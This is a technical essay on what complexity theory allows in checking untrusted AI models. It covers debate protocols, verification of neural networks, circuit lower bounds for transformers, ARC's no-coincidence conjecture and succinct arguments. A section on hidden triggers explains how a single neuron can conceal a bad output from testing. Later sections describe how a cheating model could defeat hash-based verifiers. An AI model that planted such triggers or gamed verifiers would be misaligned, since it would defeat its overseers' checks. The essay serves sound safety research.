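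In any debate with a polynomial-time verifier, Alice can also finish by writing out every step the verifier would take to reach a verdict. Bob then names one he claims is wrong. A new verifier can judge this longer debate by reading only three bits more than the logarithm of the number of steps (counted as gates). Debates with polynomial-time verifiers can decide every problem in PSPACE, so every PSPACE problem has a debate in which the verifier reads O(log *n*) bits, meaning at most a constant times log *n*.

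The theorem also has a converse. A verifier that reads *c* log *n* bits can look in fewer than *n*^*c* places across all possible debates. The debaters can skip every round it never looks at, because the honest debater can imagine a reply from its opponent and carry on. This leaves a debate of polynomial length and a polynomial-size table of where the verifier looks next. A program with polynomial memory can work out who wins if it is given the table. PSPACE/poly is the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory and this kind of help, which may depend on the length of the input but not on the input itself. The functions that need only O(log *n*) bits are therefore exactly those in PSPACE/poly.

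The paper concludes that a million-bit input needs only around 20 queries, however complex the problem. That is somewhat optimistic, because the constant in O(log *n*) depends on the problem. If the original verifier's calculation takes *n*³ gates, cross-examination reads 63 bits, which is still very few.

### What a slightly higher minimum would imply

Suppose somebody proved that an NP problem needs at least log *n* + 6 bits. The upper bound is log(size) + 3, so log(size) would be at least log *n* + 3, and every circuit for the problem would have at least 8*n* gates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues derive this and point out that the best known lower bound on circuit size for an explicit problem was about 5*n*, so even this small improvement on log *n* would have been a breakthrough.

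The figure of 5*n* is for circuits without exclusive-or gates. For circuits that may use any two-input gate, the record was 3.1*n* until this year. Mishra and Santhanam then raised it to 3.5*n*, according to *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026), and later to about 4*n*, according to Zhou's *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (2026).

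All these records were broken on 24 November. OpenAI's paper on matrix multiplication also proves a theorem about detecting repeated words in a list, and Zhou credits Weis with applying it to ordinary circuits. For some fixed η above zero, ordinary circuits need at least a constant times *n*(log *n*)^η gates to detect repeats, which eventually exceeds any constant multiple of *n*. The proof translates circuits into the networks that OpenAI's theorem covers. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) verifies that translation in Lean.

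The new bound removes much of the significance of 8*n*, but it doesn't supply a lower bound for debate. High debate query complexity implies large circuits, but the converse doesn't hold. For example, suppose the question is whether any number appears twice in a list of 1,024 invoice numbers, each 20 bits long. One debater names two invoices that supposedly match, which takes 20 bits. The other names a position where they supposedly differ, which takes five. The verifier reads those 25 bits and the two invoice numbers' bits at that position, so 27 bits are enough. The general lower bound for this list is 15, and log *n* + 6 is about 20.3, so these bounds don't settle whether the true minimum is above or below log *n* + 6.

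The proof also does not give a value for η. Go Check Yourself derives a bound of (*n**w*^η − 3*n*)/4 gates for 2^*w* words of 2*w* bits each, once *w* is large enough. If η were 0.1, the words would have to be more than five quadrillion bits long for this bound to reach 8*n*.

For some familiar problems, a bound of 8*n* would still be a large advance. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true or false to the variables satisfies a list of conditions, each on three variables. *A (17/7 − o(1))n Circuit Lower Bound for Binary-Encoded 3-SAT* (2026), by Yianni and Allahyar, proves a bound of only about 2.4*n* for a standard way of writing these lists. Zhou's bound grows faster than *n*, but it applies to a different encoding with many more possible variable names.

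None of the three proof barriers rules out a bound of 8*n*. The natural proofs barrier concerns proofs that a function needs more than polynomially many gates, and 8*n* is only linear. The November theorem also shows this directly, since it proves more than a linear bound. Researchers were held back by the limits of one method, gate elimination, which fixes input bits one after another and counts the gates that become unnecessary. *A Variant of the VC-dimension with Applications to Depth-3 Circuits* (2021) notes that this method cannot reach even 5*n*.

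Proving that a problem needs log *n* + 6 bits is probably harder than proving that it needs 8*n* gates. The first proof has to rule out every debate between computationally unlimited debaters, and a debate can use far more computation than a small circuit.

### Tasks that need much more reading

For most functions, the human judge must read nearly as much as for the hardest functions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues don't state this, but it follows from combining their result that debaters can skip rounds the judge doesn't read with a counting argument that Claude Shannon used for circuits.

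There are 2^(2^100) yes-or-no functions of 100 bits, because each of the 2^100 inputs can have either answer. A verifier that reads 93 bits can be written as a table with fewer than 2^93 entries for where to look and 2^93 entries for the verdict. Each place to look takes about 94 bits to write down, so the whole table takes about 2^99.6 bits. There are therefore at most about 2^(2^99.6) such verifiers, and each decides at most one function. This covers only a tiny fraction of the functions, so nearly every function needs a verifier that reads at least 94 bits. With debate, the verifier for these functions therefore reads at most 6 fewer bits than it would by reading the whole input.

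The argument doesn't identify any of these functions. The same gap exists for circuits, where almost all functions need about 2ⁿ/*n* gates, but the best known lower bounds for explicit problems are barely above linear.

Diagonalization produces examples, but not ones that anybody would want to oversee. *Oblivious Complexity Classes Revisited* (2025) reports that Kannan used it in 1982 to find problems that need 2ⁿ/*n* gates, in a class far above NP. A similar construction works for debate. Fix a number *c*, and let *m* be the number of bits it takes to describe a verifier that reads *c* log *n* bits. There are at most 2^*m* such verifiers. A program goes through the first *m* + 1 inputs. On each one, it gives the opposite of the answer that most of the remaining verifiers would give, then eliminates the verifiers it has contradicted. Each step eliminates at least half of those remaining,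 so every verifier is wrong on at least one of these inputs.

Since *m* is polynomial in *n*, the program needs only polynomial memory. So for every *c*, some problem in PSPACE needs more than *c* log *n* bits. This doesn't contradict the theorem about PSPACE/poly, because each such problem still has its own larger constant.

The construction also bears on a question that Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open. They suggest that either every efficiently computable function has very low debate query complexity, or debate can be used to prove a strong circuit lower bound. If every problem in P needed fewer than log *n* + 6 bits, P and PSPACE would be different, because some PSPACE problem needs more than 2 log *n*. Proving the first possibility would therefore require getting past the relativization and algebrization barriers, but no known barrier blocks a proof that some problem in P needs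 at least log *n* + 6 bits.

A problem that needs more than O(log *n*) bits would have to lie outside PSPACE/poly, so it could not be in P, NP or PSPACE. The natural places to look are EXP and NEXP. Finding such a problem in EXP would prove that EXP is larger than PSPACE, which is an open question. A problem of this kind in NEXP would lack polynomial-size circuits, because every problem with such circuits is in PSPACE/poly. No algebrizing proof can show that a NEXP problem lacks these circuits, and neither can a natural proof if strong pseudorandom generators exist. A program with exponential memory could use the crossing-out method to define a problem that needs nearly *n* bits, but the problem would be as artificial as the examples in PSPACE.

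### Planning for human effort

A developer can therefore rely on the low upper bounds but can't expect a proof that a realistic task requires the judge to read at least, say, 200 bits. If the judge in a proposed debate protocol reads very little, that is no reason to think the protocol is unsound.

Other arrangements have higher minimums. With one untrusted model, the verifier has to read at least 300 of the lawyer's 900 verdicts on average, and Li and colleagues proved a minimum that grows exponentially with the depth of the argument when an honest Bob has limited computing power. Both results depend on somebody in the protocol lacking information. Debate query complexity has such low minimums because it assumes the debaters know everything about the input and can compute anything. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether O(log *n*) bits would be enough for debaters with limited computing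 power.

The number of bits is also only a rough guide to human time. In the example with a million gates, 20 of the 23 bits only locate the disputed step, and a program can follow them, so a person might see just that step. Judging it could take a minute or a week. Checking one digit of an invoice counts the same as deciding whether a clinical trial has a serious flaw, and a lawyer's verdict on a finished contract counts as one bit however long the contract is.

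Smaller steps can make each judgement easier while adding few bits. If Alice replaces every gate with 1,000 simpler ones, Bob's answer grows by only ten bits. This doesn't help with a judgement that nobody knows how to split. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as open problems how much human effort questions about human values require and whether debates between real language models would need as little reading as the theory predicts.

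## Proving that a network will not or cannot do something

The protocols described so far check a model's work one task at a time. A developer might also want to prove, before anyone uses the model, that it will never produce a certain bad output, whatever the input, or that no network of its size and type can perform a certain dangerous task.

### Hidden triggers

A neural network consists of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers called weights, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum. In many networks this function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0.

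A single neuron is enough to hide a bad output from testing. With the right weights, it outputs 1 for one particular pattern of 100 bits and 0 for all others. A trillion random tests would have less than a one in a billion billion chance of finding that pattern.

Choosing the tests more cleverly doesn't help, because the outputs on other inputs give no clue to the pattern. Williams explains in *Some Ways of Thinking Algorithmically About Impossibility* (2017) that a method that only runs a circuit and looks at the outputs has to try every input, here all 2¹⁰⁰, before it can rule out such a pattern. No efficient check is therefore possible for a network that nobody can look inside. But anyone who can read the neuron's weights can see the pattern at once, so when the weights are available, the counterexample rules out only methods that ignore them.

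A provable guarantee also needs an exact definition of a bad output, such as a formula or a second network that labels outputs. Suppose instead that a bad output is any document a lawyer would reject, and that the network simply copies its input. The network is then safe only if the lawyer would approve every *n*-bit document, and Fortnow and Sipser's 1988 oracle shows that no single model can prove such a claim for every possible judge. An exact definition may still miss outputs that a person would object to, and the guarantee doesn't cover those.

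### Why exact checking is hard

No known method can quickly check every network, even given the weights and an exact definition. The wedding seating problem shows why. Suppose a wedding has 100 guests, three tables and 500 pairs of guests who have quarrelled. A network gets 300 inputs, one for each combination of guest and table. Each input is 1 if the guest may sit at that table and 0 otherwise.

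1. For each guest, one neuron computes ReLU(1 − *a*₁ − *a*₂ − *a*₃), where the three inputs are that guest's tables. It outputs 1 if the guest has no seat.
2. For each quarrelling pair and each table, one neuron computes ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1). It outputs 1 if both guests are at that table.
3. A final neuron subtracts the sum of all these outputs from 1 and applies ReLU.

The final neuron outputs 1 if the input describes a valid seating plan and 0 otherwise. Some input therefore makes this network of 1,601 neurons output 1 if and only if a valid plan exists. Checking whether a network can ever output 1 is called NP-hard because a fast method that worked for every network would also solve every seating problem, and therefore every other problem in NP, since they all translate into seating problems.

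In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that checking ReLU networks is NP-hard when the inputs can vary continuously. In that case, the seating network would need a few more neurons to detect inputs that are neither close to 0 nor close to 1.

NP-hardness doesn't prove that fast checking is impossible. A polynomial-time method that works for every network exists if and only if P = NP. The barriers to settling P versus NP therefore also block a proof that such a method does or doesn't exist.

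The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 changes little here. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) describes an algorithm that solves *k*-SAT (the generalization of 3-SAT to *k* variables per condition) with *n* variables in about 2^(O(*n* log log *n*/√(log *n*))) steps. The usual translation of a network into *k*-SAT creates at least one variable per neuron. For a million neurons, the exponent would be about 970,000 even if the constant hidden in the O were 1. If the network has only 100 input bits, trying all 2¹⁰⁰ inputs is much faster. Fortnow makes a similar point about the travelling salesman problem, where translation also adds too many variables for the new algorithm to help.

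### Where Rice's theorem applies

By Rice's theorem (1953), no program can always decide, for an arbitrary program, whether the function that program computes has a given property, unless all computable functions have the property or none do. Some computable functions never give a bad output and others do, so the theorem seems to rule out checking for this property altogether.

The theorem is about programs that accept inputs of any length. A network with a fixed maximum input length has finitely many inputs, so a program could in principle try them all. Williams makes the same point about circuits. If a language model reads at most 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000, it has about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs. Trying them all would take far too long, but a method that uses the model's weights might not have to.

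Rice's theorem becomes relevant if an AI agent runs the network in a loop and can store unlimited notes. Such an agent could run any program, so no method can decide for every agent whether it will ever take a given action. Limiting the agent's steps and storage makes the question finite again.

Even without those limits, the theorem rules out only a method that works for all programs. Proving something about one program can be easy. A program that ignores its input and prints 0 will obviously never print 1.

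### Certifying a particular network

NP-hardness also concerns methods that must work on every network, and some networks are easy to check. Suppose a network has two inputs, *x* and *y*, each between 0 and 1, and its output is ReLU(*x* + *y* − 1) + ReLU(*x* − *y*). The developer needs to show that the output never exceeds 1.6.

Neither neuron can output more than 1, so the network's output is at most 2. This bound is too loose, but splitting the inputs into two cases tightens it. If *y* is at most ½, the first neuron outputs at most ½ and the second at most 1. If *y* is at least ½, the first outputs at most 1 and the second at most ½. The network's output is therefore never more than 1.5. This proof covers infinitely many inputs without testing any of them. Dividing the range of *y* into *k* equal parts lowers the bound to 1 + 1/*k*, which approaches the true maximum of 1 as *k* grows.

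Many verification tools compute bounds on a network's outputs and split the problem into cases when the bounds are too loose. A network with many neurons may need an enormous number of cases. Each ReLU neuron is either on or off, so 300 neurons have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Katz and colleagues could still check experimental networks of that size, designed to help drones avoid collisions, because they didn't have to consider most combinations separately.

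By 2025, the best tools could handle image classifiers with millions of weights, but typically only for small changes to a given image. Large language models have hundreds of billions of weights, and their developers care about all inputs. The existing tools are therefore far from providing a useful guarantee for such a model, although no theorem rules one out. Fortnow writes in *AI and Intro Theory* (Computational Complexity, 2025) that good tools now solve many practical cases of NP-complete problems, and that NP-completeness has become a reason to try other approaches instead of giving up.

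A developer can also train a network so that the bounds are easy to compute. This is less promising for a network from an untrusted source, because under cryptographic assumptions some properties of a network's weights cannot be detected efficiently. For tasks with an exact specification, a self-proving model is an alternative that requires less computation. It proves each answer as it gives it, so nobody has to check all possible inputs in advance.

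### The no-coincidence conjecture

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, hopes for something weaker than a proof but more informative than testing. Its 2025 paper *A computational no-coincidence principle* proposes a conjecture about when circuits have short explanations. The idea comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who suggested that whenever an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, if 3s made up 11% of the digits of π instead of 10%, mathematicians would expect to find out why.

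ARC's version is about reversible circuits, in which every gate can be run backwards, so different inputs always give different outputs. Let C be a reversible circuit with 3*n* input bits and 3*n* output bits. Call an input or output "zero-ended" if its last *n* bits are all 0. The property P(C) holds if C never turns a zero-ended input into a zero-ended output. The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time verification algorithm V, which receives C and an advice string π, such that:

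- for every C with the property P(C), there is some π, of length polynomial in the size of C, for which V(C, π) = 1;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits C, there is no such π.

P(C) would be an extraordinary coincidence in a circuit that behaved like a random shuffle of its inputs. If *n* is 10, there are 2²⁰ (about a million) zero-ended inputs, and each has about a one in 1,024 chance of giving a zero-ended output. The expected number of zero-ended outputs from these inputs is therefore about 1,024, and the probability that there are none is roughly *e*⁻¹⁰²⁴, or one in 10⁴⁴⁴.

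Some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. If C flips every bit, any input that ends in zeros gives an output that ends in ones. The advice string could include this explanation, and V could check it. The conjecture is that every circuit with the property has some structure that lets V distinguish it from most random circuits.

ARC first considered circuits with one output bit and the property of always outputting 1. That version was too easy, because V could run the circuit on a few random inputs without using the advice. In the current version, a typical random circuit violates P on only about one in 2ⁿ of the inputs that end in zeros, so when *n* is 100, sampling has almost no chance of finding a violation.

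### What a positive answer would give interpretability

A trained network predicts its training data far better than a network with random weights. ARC wants to explain this difference fully in terms of the network's internal structure. People don't need to understand the explanation, as long as a program can use it. The program could then estimate how often a network will do something too rare to show up in testing, or detect when a network gives a familiar-looking answer for an unfamiliar reason.

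A positive answer would support ARC's belief that such explanations exist. It would not provide a way to find them, since the conjecture is only that a suitable advice string exists. The conjecture also concerns a specific property of reversible circuits, so somebody would still have to extend the idea to neural networks.

An explanation that V accepts would not be a proof either. Suppose a circuit leaves the first *n* bits alone and thoroughly scrambles the other 2*n*. That leaves only 2ⁿ cases to consider, each with about a one in 2ⁿ chance of violating P, so about 37% of such circuits satisfy P by luck. V has to accept all of those, and ARC expects it to also accept some similar circuits that violate P. This is a serious limitation for a developer worried about one hidden trigger.

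A little evidence supports the conjecture. Neyman, a researcher at ARC, reports that in experiments with small reversible circuits, the structure responsible for the property was obvious. This is only weak evidence about large circuits, where structure could be much harder to see. *Amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* (2025) shows that, under an additional assumption, a weakened form of the conjecture implies much stronger forms.

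### Why refuting the conjecture would prove NP ≠ coNP

If the conjecture is false, ARC would like to know, because it might change its research direction. But a refutation would be a major result in complexity theory. The argument is short:

1. P(C) is a coNP property. If it fails, a single zero-ended input with a zero-ended output proves this.
2. Suppose that NP = coNP. Every circuit with the property then has a short proof of it, which a polynomial-time program can check.
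3. Let V be this program and π the proof. V accepts every circuit that has the property, with the right π, and never accepts any other circuit.
4. So the conjecture is true, as long as at least 99% of random reversible circuits lack the property.

Refuting the conjecture and showing that the condition in step 4 holds would therefore prove NP ≠ coNP. Hilton, discussing the conjecture for ARC, considers the condition very likely because it follows from the widely held belief that random reversible circuits behave like random shuffles. If the condition failed, the property would no longer be an outrageous coincidence, and ARC would have to abandon the conjecture anyway.

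NP ≠ coNP in turn implies P ≠ NP. Swapping the yes and no outputs of a polynomial-time program gives another polynomial-time program, so if P and NP were equal, NP and coNP would be equal too. A refutation would therefore have to overcome the relativization and algebrization barriers.

The 99% figure makes the conjecture much weaker than NP = coNP. If V had to reject every circuit without the property, the two would be equivalent, because a seating problem can be turned into a circuit with three blocks of *n* bits. The circuit leaves its input unchanged if the first block describes a valid plan, and flips every bit of the last block if it doesn't. A zero-ended input then gives a zero-ended output exactly when the plan is valid, so P(C) holds exactly when no valid plan exists. Short, reliable proofs of P(C) would therefore give short proofs that a seating problem has no solution.

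Proving the conjecture may be no easier than refuting it. ARC suspects that the conjecture, if true, cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by pure chance. Researchers might still find a particular V that seems to work and test it on many circuits, but their confidence in it would then rest on those tests instead of a proof.

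### Transformers as threshold circuits

A proof that a network *cannot* do something has to cover all possible weights, so it requires a mathematical description of everything that networks of a given type can compute.

A threshold gate adds up its inputs with fixed weights and outputs 1 if the sum reaches a certain value, and 0 otherwise. TC0 is the class of problems that circuits of threshold gates can solve with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with the length of the input.

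These circuits are stronger than polynomial-size circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates with a fixed number of layers, which cannot compute parity. For the 900 yes-or-no answers, 901 gates in two layers are enough to tell whether the number of yeses is odd or even. Gate *k* in the first layer outputs 1 if at least *k* answers are yes. The single gate in the second layer adds the outputs of the odd-numbered gates, subtracts those of the even-numbered gates, and outputs 1 if the result is at least 1. If there are five yeses, the sum is 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, and if there are six, it is 0.

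ReLU networks can easily imitate threshold gates. If *s* and *t* are whole numbers, ReLU(*s* − *t* + 1) − ReLU(*s* − *t*) equals 1 when *s* is at least *t*, and 0 otherwise. Smooth neurons are similar. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026) considers networks of neurons that use the S-shaped sigmoid function. If the weights are of moderate size and the outputs for yes and no differ clearly, these networks can compute the same functions as circuits of majority gates with the same number of layers, with at most a polynomial difference in size.

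Transformers fit this description too. A transformer processes all the tokens of a text at once, and its number of layers doesn't depend on the text's length. In each layer, every position takes a weighted average of information from other positions and passes it through a small network. These steps add, multiply and divide rounded numbers, which threshold circuits can do in a fixed number of layers. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that TC0 circuits can compute a single pass through such a transformer if the number of digits in each number grows no faster than the logarithm of the text's length.

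### How written steps add power

Suppose five cups stand in a row, each hiding a ball of a different colour. The task is to work out where each ball ends up after following a list of instructions for rearranging the cups. Theorists believe that TC0 circuits cannot solve this for lists of every length, but nobody has proved it.

The task is easy for a model that can write out intermediate steps. It writes down the order of the balls after the first instruction, reads this back, applies the second instruction, and so on. Every token it writes goes through all the layers again, so a model with 50 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can carry out 50,000 layers of computation in sequence. Merrill and Sabharwal also proved that polynomially many written steps let transformers solve every problem in P.

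A proof that a transformer can't do something in one pass doesn't apply to the same transformer when it writes out intermediate steps. Showing that no polynomial number of written steps is enough would require proving that the task is outside P. For a task in NP, that would prove P ≠ NP.

TC0 also describes how a task's difficulty grows with its length, which may matter little at realistic lengths. A network could handle the cups by combining neighbouring instructions in pairs, then repeatedly combining the results in pairs. A million instructions take 20 rounds, so 100 layers are enough if each round takes five. So even a proof that no fixed number of layers works for all lengths would not show that a real model fails on a million instructions.

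### Inability proofs and the natural proofs barrier

A theorem that no fixed-depth network of polynomial size can perform a task is a circuit lower bound. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) shows that if polynomial-size ReLU networks with limited-precision weights need more and more layers to perform a yes-or-no task as the input gets longer, however slowly the number grows, then the task lies outside TC0. Proving that a task lies outside TC0 is a famous open problem, and nobody has done it for any explicit task of practical interest.

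The natural proofs barrier applies to TC0 if TC0 contains pseudorandom functions. The construction described earlier applies a generator *n* times in a row, which takes more layers than TC0 allows. But in 1997 Moni Naor and Omer Reingold constructed pseudorandom functions in TC0 that are secure if certain number theory problems, such as factoring, are hard.

A natural proof that some task lies outside TC0 would give a fast way to tell pseudorandom functions computable in TC0 from random ones. If these pseudorandom functions are secure enough, no such proof exists. As with P/poly, a proof that uses diagonalization could still avoid the barrier.

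### What researchers have proved about shallow networks

The strongest results are for networks with two or three layers. In 2016 Daniel Kane and Ryan Williams found a problem in P for which circuits with two layers of threshold gates need about *n*^1.5 gates and *n*^2.5 connections, ignoring logarithmic factors. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* extends both bounds to sigmoid networks with three layers and weights of moderate size. If *n* is 1,000, *n*^1.5 is about 32,000 neurons. Such a bound does not limit what a language model with millions of neurons in dozens of layers can compute.

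Harder problems allow slightly higher bounds. *Almost-Everywhere Near-Cubic Wire Lower Bounds for SYM◦THR and THR◦THR* (Nag, 2026) proves that two-layer threshold circuits with somewhat fewer than *n*³ connections can hardly do better than guessing on a problem that takes exponential time even with an oracle for NP.

Exponential bounds exist for more restricted circuits, but adding a layer can remove them. *UPP^cc is Not Closed Under Intersection* (October 2026) studies circuits with one threshold gate on top of a layer of majority gates. It gives a function F that small circuits of this type can compute, but computing the AND of two copies of F takes at least 2^(Ω(√*n*)) gates in such a circuit. With one more layer, a small circuit can compute both copies and combine them with an AND gate.

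Results about threshold gates also don't always carry over to other neurons. Threshold circuits with any fixed number of layers need a number of connections that grows faster than *n* to compute the parity of *n* bits. Sigmoid networks with three layers can compute it with a constant times *n* connections, so a proof that a network cannot do something has to specify the type of neuron as well as the size and the number of layers.

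None of the AI-generated results from October and November 2026 settles whether explicit problems lie outside TC0. The titles in the theoretical computer science part of the *OpenAI Math Collection* include lower bounds for other kinds of circuit, but not for TC0. The November bound for detecting repeated words applies to circuits whose gates have two inputs each. It doesn't help here because a shallow network can easily solve the problem in Zhou's account by comparing all pairs of words at once and combining the results with one OR gate.

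Another November paper came closer to producing a lower bound. In *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way*, Chukhin, Gajulapalli and colleagues (2026) proved that at least one of two statements is true. The first is that some problem in NE, a version of NEXP with a time limit of 2^(O(*n*)), needs circuits with about 2ⁿ/(2*n*) gates, which would put it far outside TC0. The second is a variant of VP ≠ VNP in which circuits may use only the constants 1 and −1. They also showed that this variant follows from VP ≠ VNP over any single field, which Anthropic and OpenAI proved that month. The second statement is therefore true, so the theorem no longer gives any information about the first.

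As of early December 2026, there was no known proof that even the hardest problems in NEXP lie outside TC0, so a developer can't expect a theorem showing that a large transformer is unable to perform some realistic task.

### How better checking could lead to proofs of inability

The two kinds of guarantee are connected, because a fast enough method for checking networks would imply a circuit lower bound. Williams showed that if an algorithm could take any polynomial-size circuit with *n* input bits and decide in about 2ⁿ/*n*¹⁰ steps whether the circuit ever outputs 1, then some NEXP problem would have no polynomial-size circuits. Such an algorithm would be only slightly faster than trying all 2ⁿ inputs.

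The enormous tiling puzzle illustrates the argument. Suppose the floor has 2ⁿ squares, and suppose, for contradiction, that every NEXP problem has small circuits.

1. By a theorem of Impagliazzo, Kabanets and Wigderson, whenever a valid plan exists, there is one so regular that a small circuit can output the tile on any given square.
2. A program can guess this circuit instead of guessing the whole plan.
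3. It then builds a second circuit that outputs 1 for any square whose tile clashes with a neighbour.
4. It uses the fast checking method to confirm that the second circuit never outputs 1. This takes less time than looking at every square.

The same approach would speed up every problem that a program can solve by guessing and checking in 2ⁿ steps. But diagonalization shows that some of these problems cannot be sped up that much, so the assumption about small circuits must be false.

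Williams used this method to prove that NEXP contains problems beyond fixed-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates, even with extra gates that test whether the number of ones is divisible by a fixed number. Threshold circuits are the natural next target. The checking method has to work for every circuit of the given type, not just typical networks. For unrestricted circuits, such a checking method would imply that NEXP ⊄ P/poly, which algebrizing methods can't prove, so even a tiny guaranteed improvement on exhaustive search may be very hard to achieve.

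### Limits that follow from missing information

Some theorems about what a network cannot do are easy to prove because they depend on how much information the network can store rather than on what it can compute. A network with a billion weights of 16 bits each contains 16 billion bits, or two gigabytes. There are at most 2^(16 billion) such networks with a given structure, so they can reproduce at most that many different files from a fixed prompt. If someone picks a three-gigabyte file at random, the chance that any of these networks can reproduce it is at most one in 2^(8 billion).

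If someone randomly chooses a 100-bit key after training and never gives the model any information about it, the model has a one in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of guessing the key in one attempt. This would be true even if P = PSPACE, so the proof barriers don't affect it.

A developer can use such limits by keeping passwords and private records out of a model's training data and making sure the model can't access them. This works much less well for dangerous skills, because a model may be able to work out a missing step from other things it has learned, and an agent with internet access can look it up.

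## Soundness without unproved assumptions

Some of the most efficient ways to check an untrusted model are secure only against cheaters with limited computing power. They include succinct arguments for ordinary computation and the version of Chen and colleagues' protocol that uses a cryptographic hash. Their soundness depends on the assumption that certain mathematical problems are hard, and in autumn 2026 AI systems refuted several assumptions of this kind. Researchers would prefer a guarantee that doesn't need one.

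### A short commitment to a long record

Joe Kilian (1992) and Silvio Micali (1994) designed the basic succinct argument. Suppose a model runs a program of a billion steps and reports the result. It could send a record of every step, but reading it would take as long as running the program. Around 1990, theorists learned to rewrite such a record as a *probabilistically checkable proof*, in which an error anywhere in the original spreads through much of the new version. A verifier who reads a few random places then has at least an even chance of catching a false result, and repeating the check raises that chance as far as desired. The check works only if the model can't alter the rewritten record after learning which places the verifier will read.

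A hash function can hold the model to one record. It turns, say, 512 bits into 256, and it is *collision-resistant* if nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output. The argument goes as follows:

1. The verifier picks a hash function *h* at random from a large family and sends it to the model.
2. The model cuts the rewritten record into 256-bit blocks. It hashes neighbouring blocks in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single 256-bit value, the root, is left. It sends only the root.
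3. The verifier picks random places in the record.
4. The model sends the blocks at those places, along with the neighbouring hashes that the verifier needs to work up to the root. With a billion blocks, this takes 30 hashes per block, or 960 bytes.
5. The verifier recomputes each path, confirms that it ends at the root, and checks the blocks.

In a record with four blocks, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, the model computes *u* = *h*(*a*, *b*) and *v* = *h*(*c*, *d*), and the root is *h*(*u*, *v*). To reveal *c*, it sends *c*, *d* and *u*. To pass off a different block *c*′ as *c*, it needs some *d*′ and *u*′ for which *h*(*u*′, *h*(*c*′, *d*′)) equals the root. Either the inputs to the last hash differ from (*u*, *v*), and those two pairs collide, or they are the same, and (*c*′, *d*′) and (*c*, *d*) collide.

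Suppose a cheating model often convinces the verifier of a false result. Someone could run it up to step 2, save its state, and ask about many different places, restoring the state each time. If its answers about each place always agreed, they would form one fixed record of a false result that passes too many checks, which is impossible. So some two answers about the same place must differ, and those two contain a collision. A successful cheater would therefore give its owner a practical method for finding collisions. The rewindable protocol of Guan and colleagues actually performs this rewinding, which here is only a step in the proof, so it needs no hash function.

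Soundness here can only be computational, because there are 2⁵¹² inputs and only 2²⁵⁶ outputs, so collisions exist. A model with unlimited computing power could find one.

Micali's version removes the conversation. The model calculates which places to reveal by hashing the root, and the proof is a file that anyone can check. But a cheater can try one root after another in private until the places selected let it pass. If each attempt has a one in 2⁴⁰ chance of success, about a trillion attempts will probably be enough. Guan and colleagues say this is why deployed systems aim for a work factor of 2¹²⁸. The security proof for Micali's version also treats the hash function as a random oracle, which is a stronger assumption than collision resistance.

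### Why proving the assumption would prove P ≠ NP

If P = NP, no hash function is collision-resistant. The question "Are there two different inputs that have the same hash and whose combined bits begin with the string *s*?" is in NP, because such a pair is a short proof that the answer is yes. If P = NP, a program can therefore answer it quickly for any *s*. The program can find a collision by starting with an empty string and adding one bit at a time, choosing each bit so that the answer stays yes. For two 512-bit inputs, this takes about a thousand questions, because the inputs have 1,024 bits in total.

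An unconditional proof that collision-resistant hash functions exist would therefore prove P ≠ NP, and it could neither relativize nor algebrize.

Replacing the hash function with another tool wouldn't avoid this. As in debate, a program with polynomial memory can compute the best strategy against a polynomial-time verifier. If P = PSPACE, a polynomial-time cheater can do the same, so computational soundness would be no easier to achieve than statistical soundness. A proof that some protocol is computationally but not statistically sound would therefore also prove P ≠ PSPACE.

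Even a proof of P ≠ NP wouldn't show that collision-resistant hash functions exist. P ≠ NP means that every fast program fails on *some* instances of an NP problem, while cryptography needs problems that are hard on randomly chosen instances. Even one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, aren't known to imply collision-resistant hash functions. In 1998 Daniel Simon constructed an oracle relative to which one-way functions exist but collision-resistant hash functions don't, so no relativizing argument can derive the second from the first.

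### The double role of pseudorandom functions

The natural proofs barrier is connected to the hash-tree argument in a different way, through pseudorandom functions. Cryptographers can turn any collision-resistant hash function into a one-way function, any one-way function into a pseudorandom generator, and any pseudorandom generator into pseudorandom functions. The last step uses the binary tree from Razborov and Rudich's argument. If pseudorandom functions don't exist, neither do collision-resistant hash functions, and the hash-tree argument is insecure whichever hash function the verifier picks.

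Pseudorandom functions are also why natural proofs fail, since such a proof would contain a fast test that distinguishes pseudorandom functions from random ones. A natural proof that no network of feasible size could perform a dangerous task would also provide an attack on every hash function.

A natural proof that very strong hash functions exist would contradict itself, because it would also give a way to break the pseudorandom generators built from them. Proving cryptographic soundness therefore runs into all three barriers.

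If pseudorandom functions turned out not to exist, the natural proofs barrier would no longer apply, but researchers would still have to find natural proofs of lower bounds.

In a middle case, hash functions exist but are weaker than cryptographers think. Suppose the best attack on a *k*-bit function took *k*^(log₂ *k*) steps. This grows faster than any polynomial, so hash-tree arguments would still be sound against polynomial-time cheaters, but a 256-bit function could be broken in only 2⁶⁴ steps. Users would need about 2,500 bits for the attack to take 2¹²⁸ steps. If every pseudorandom generator were this weak, the argument for the natural proofs barrier would no longer work.

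### The hypotheses that fell in autumn 2026

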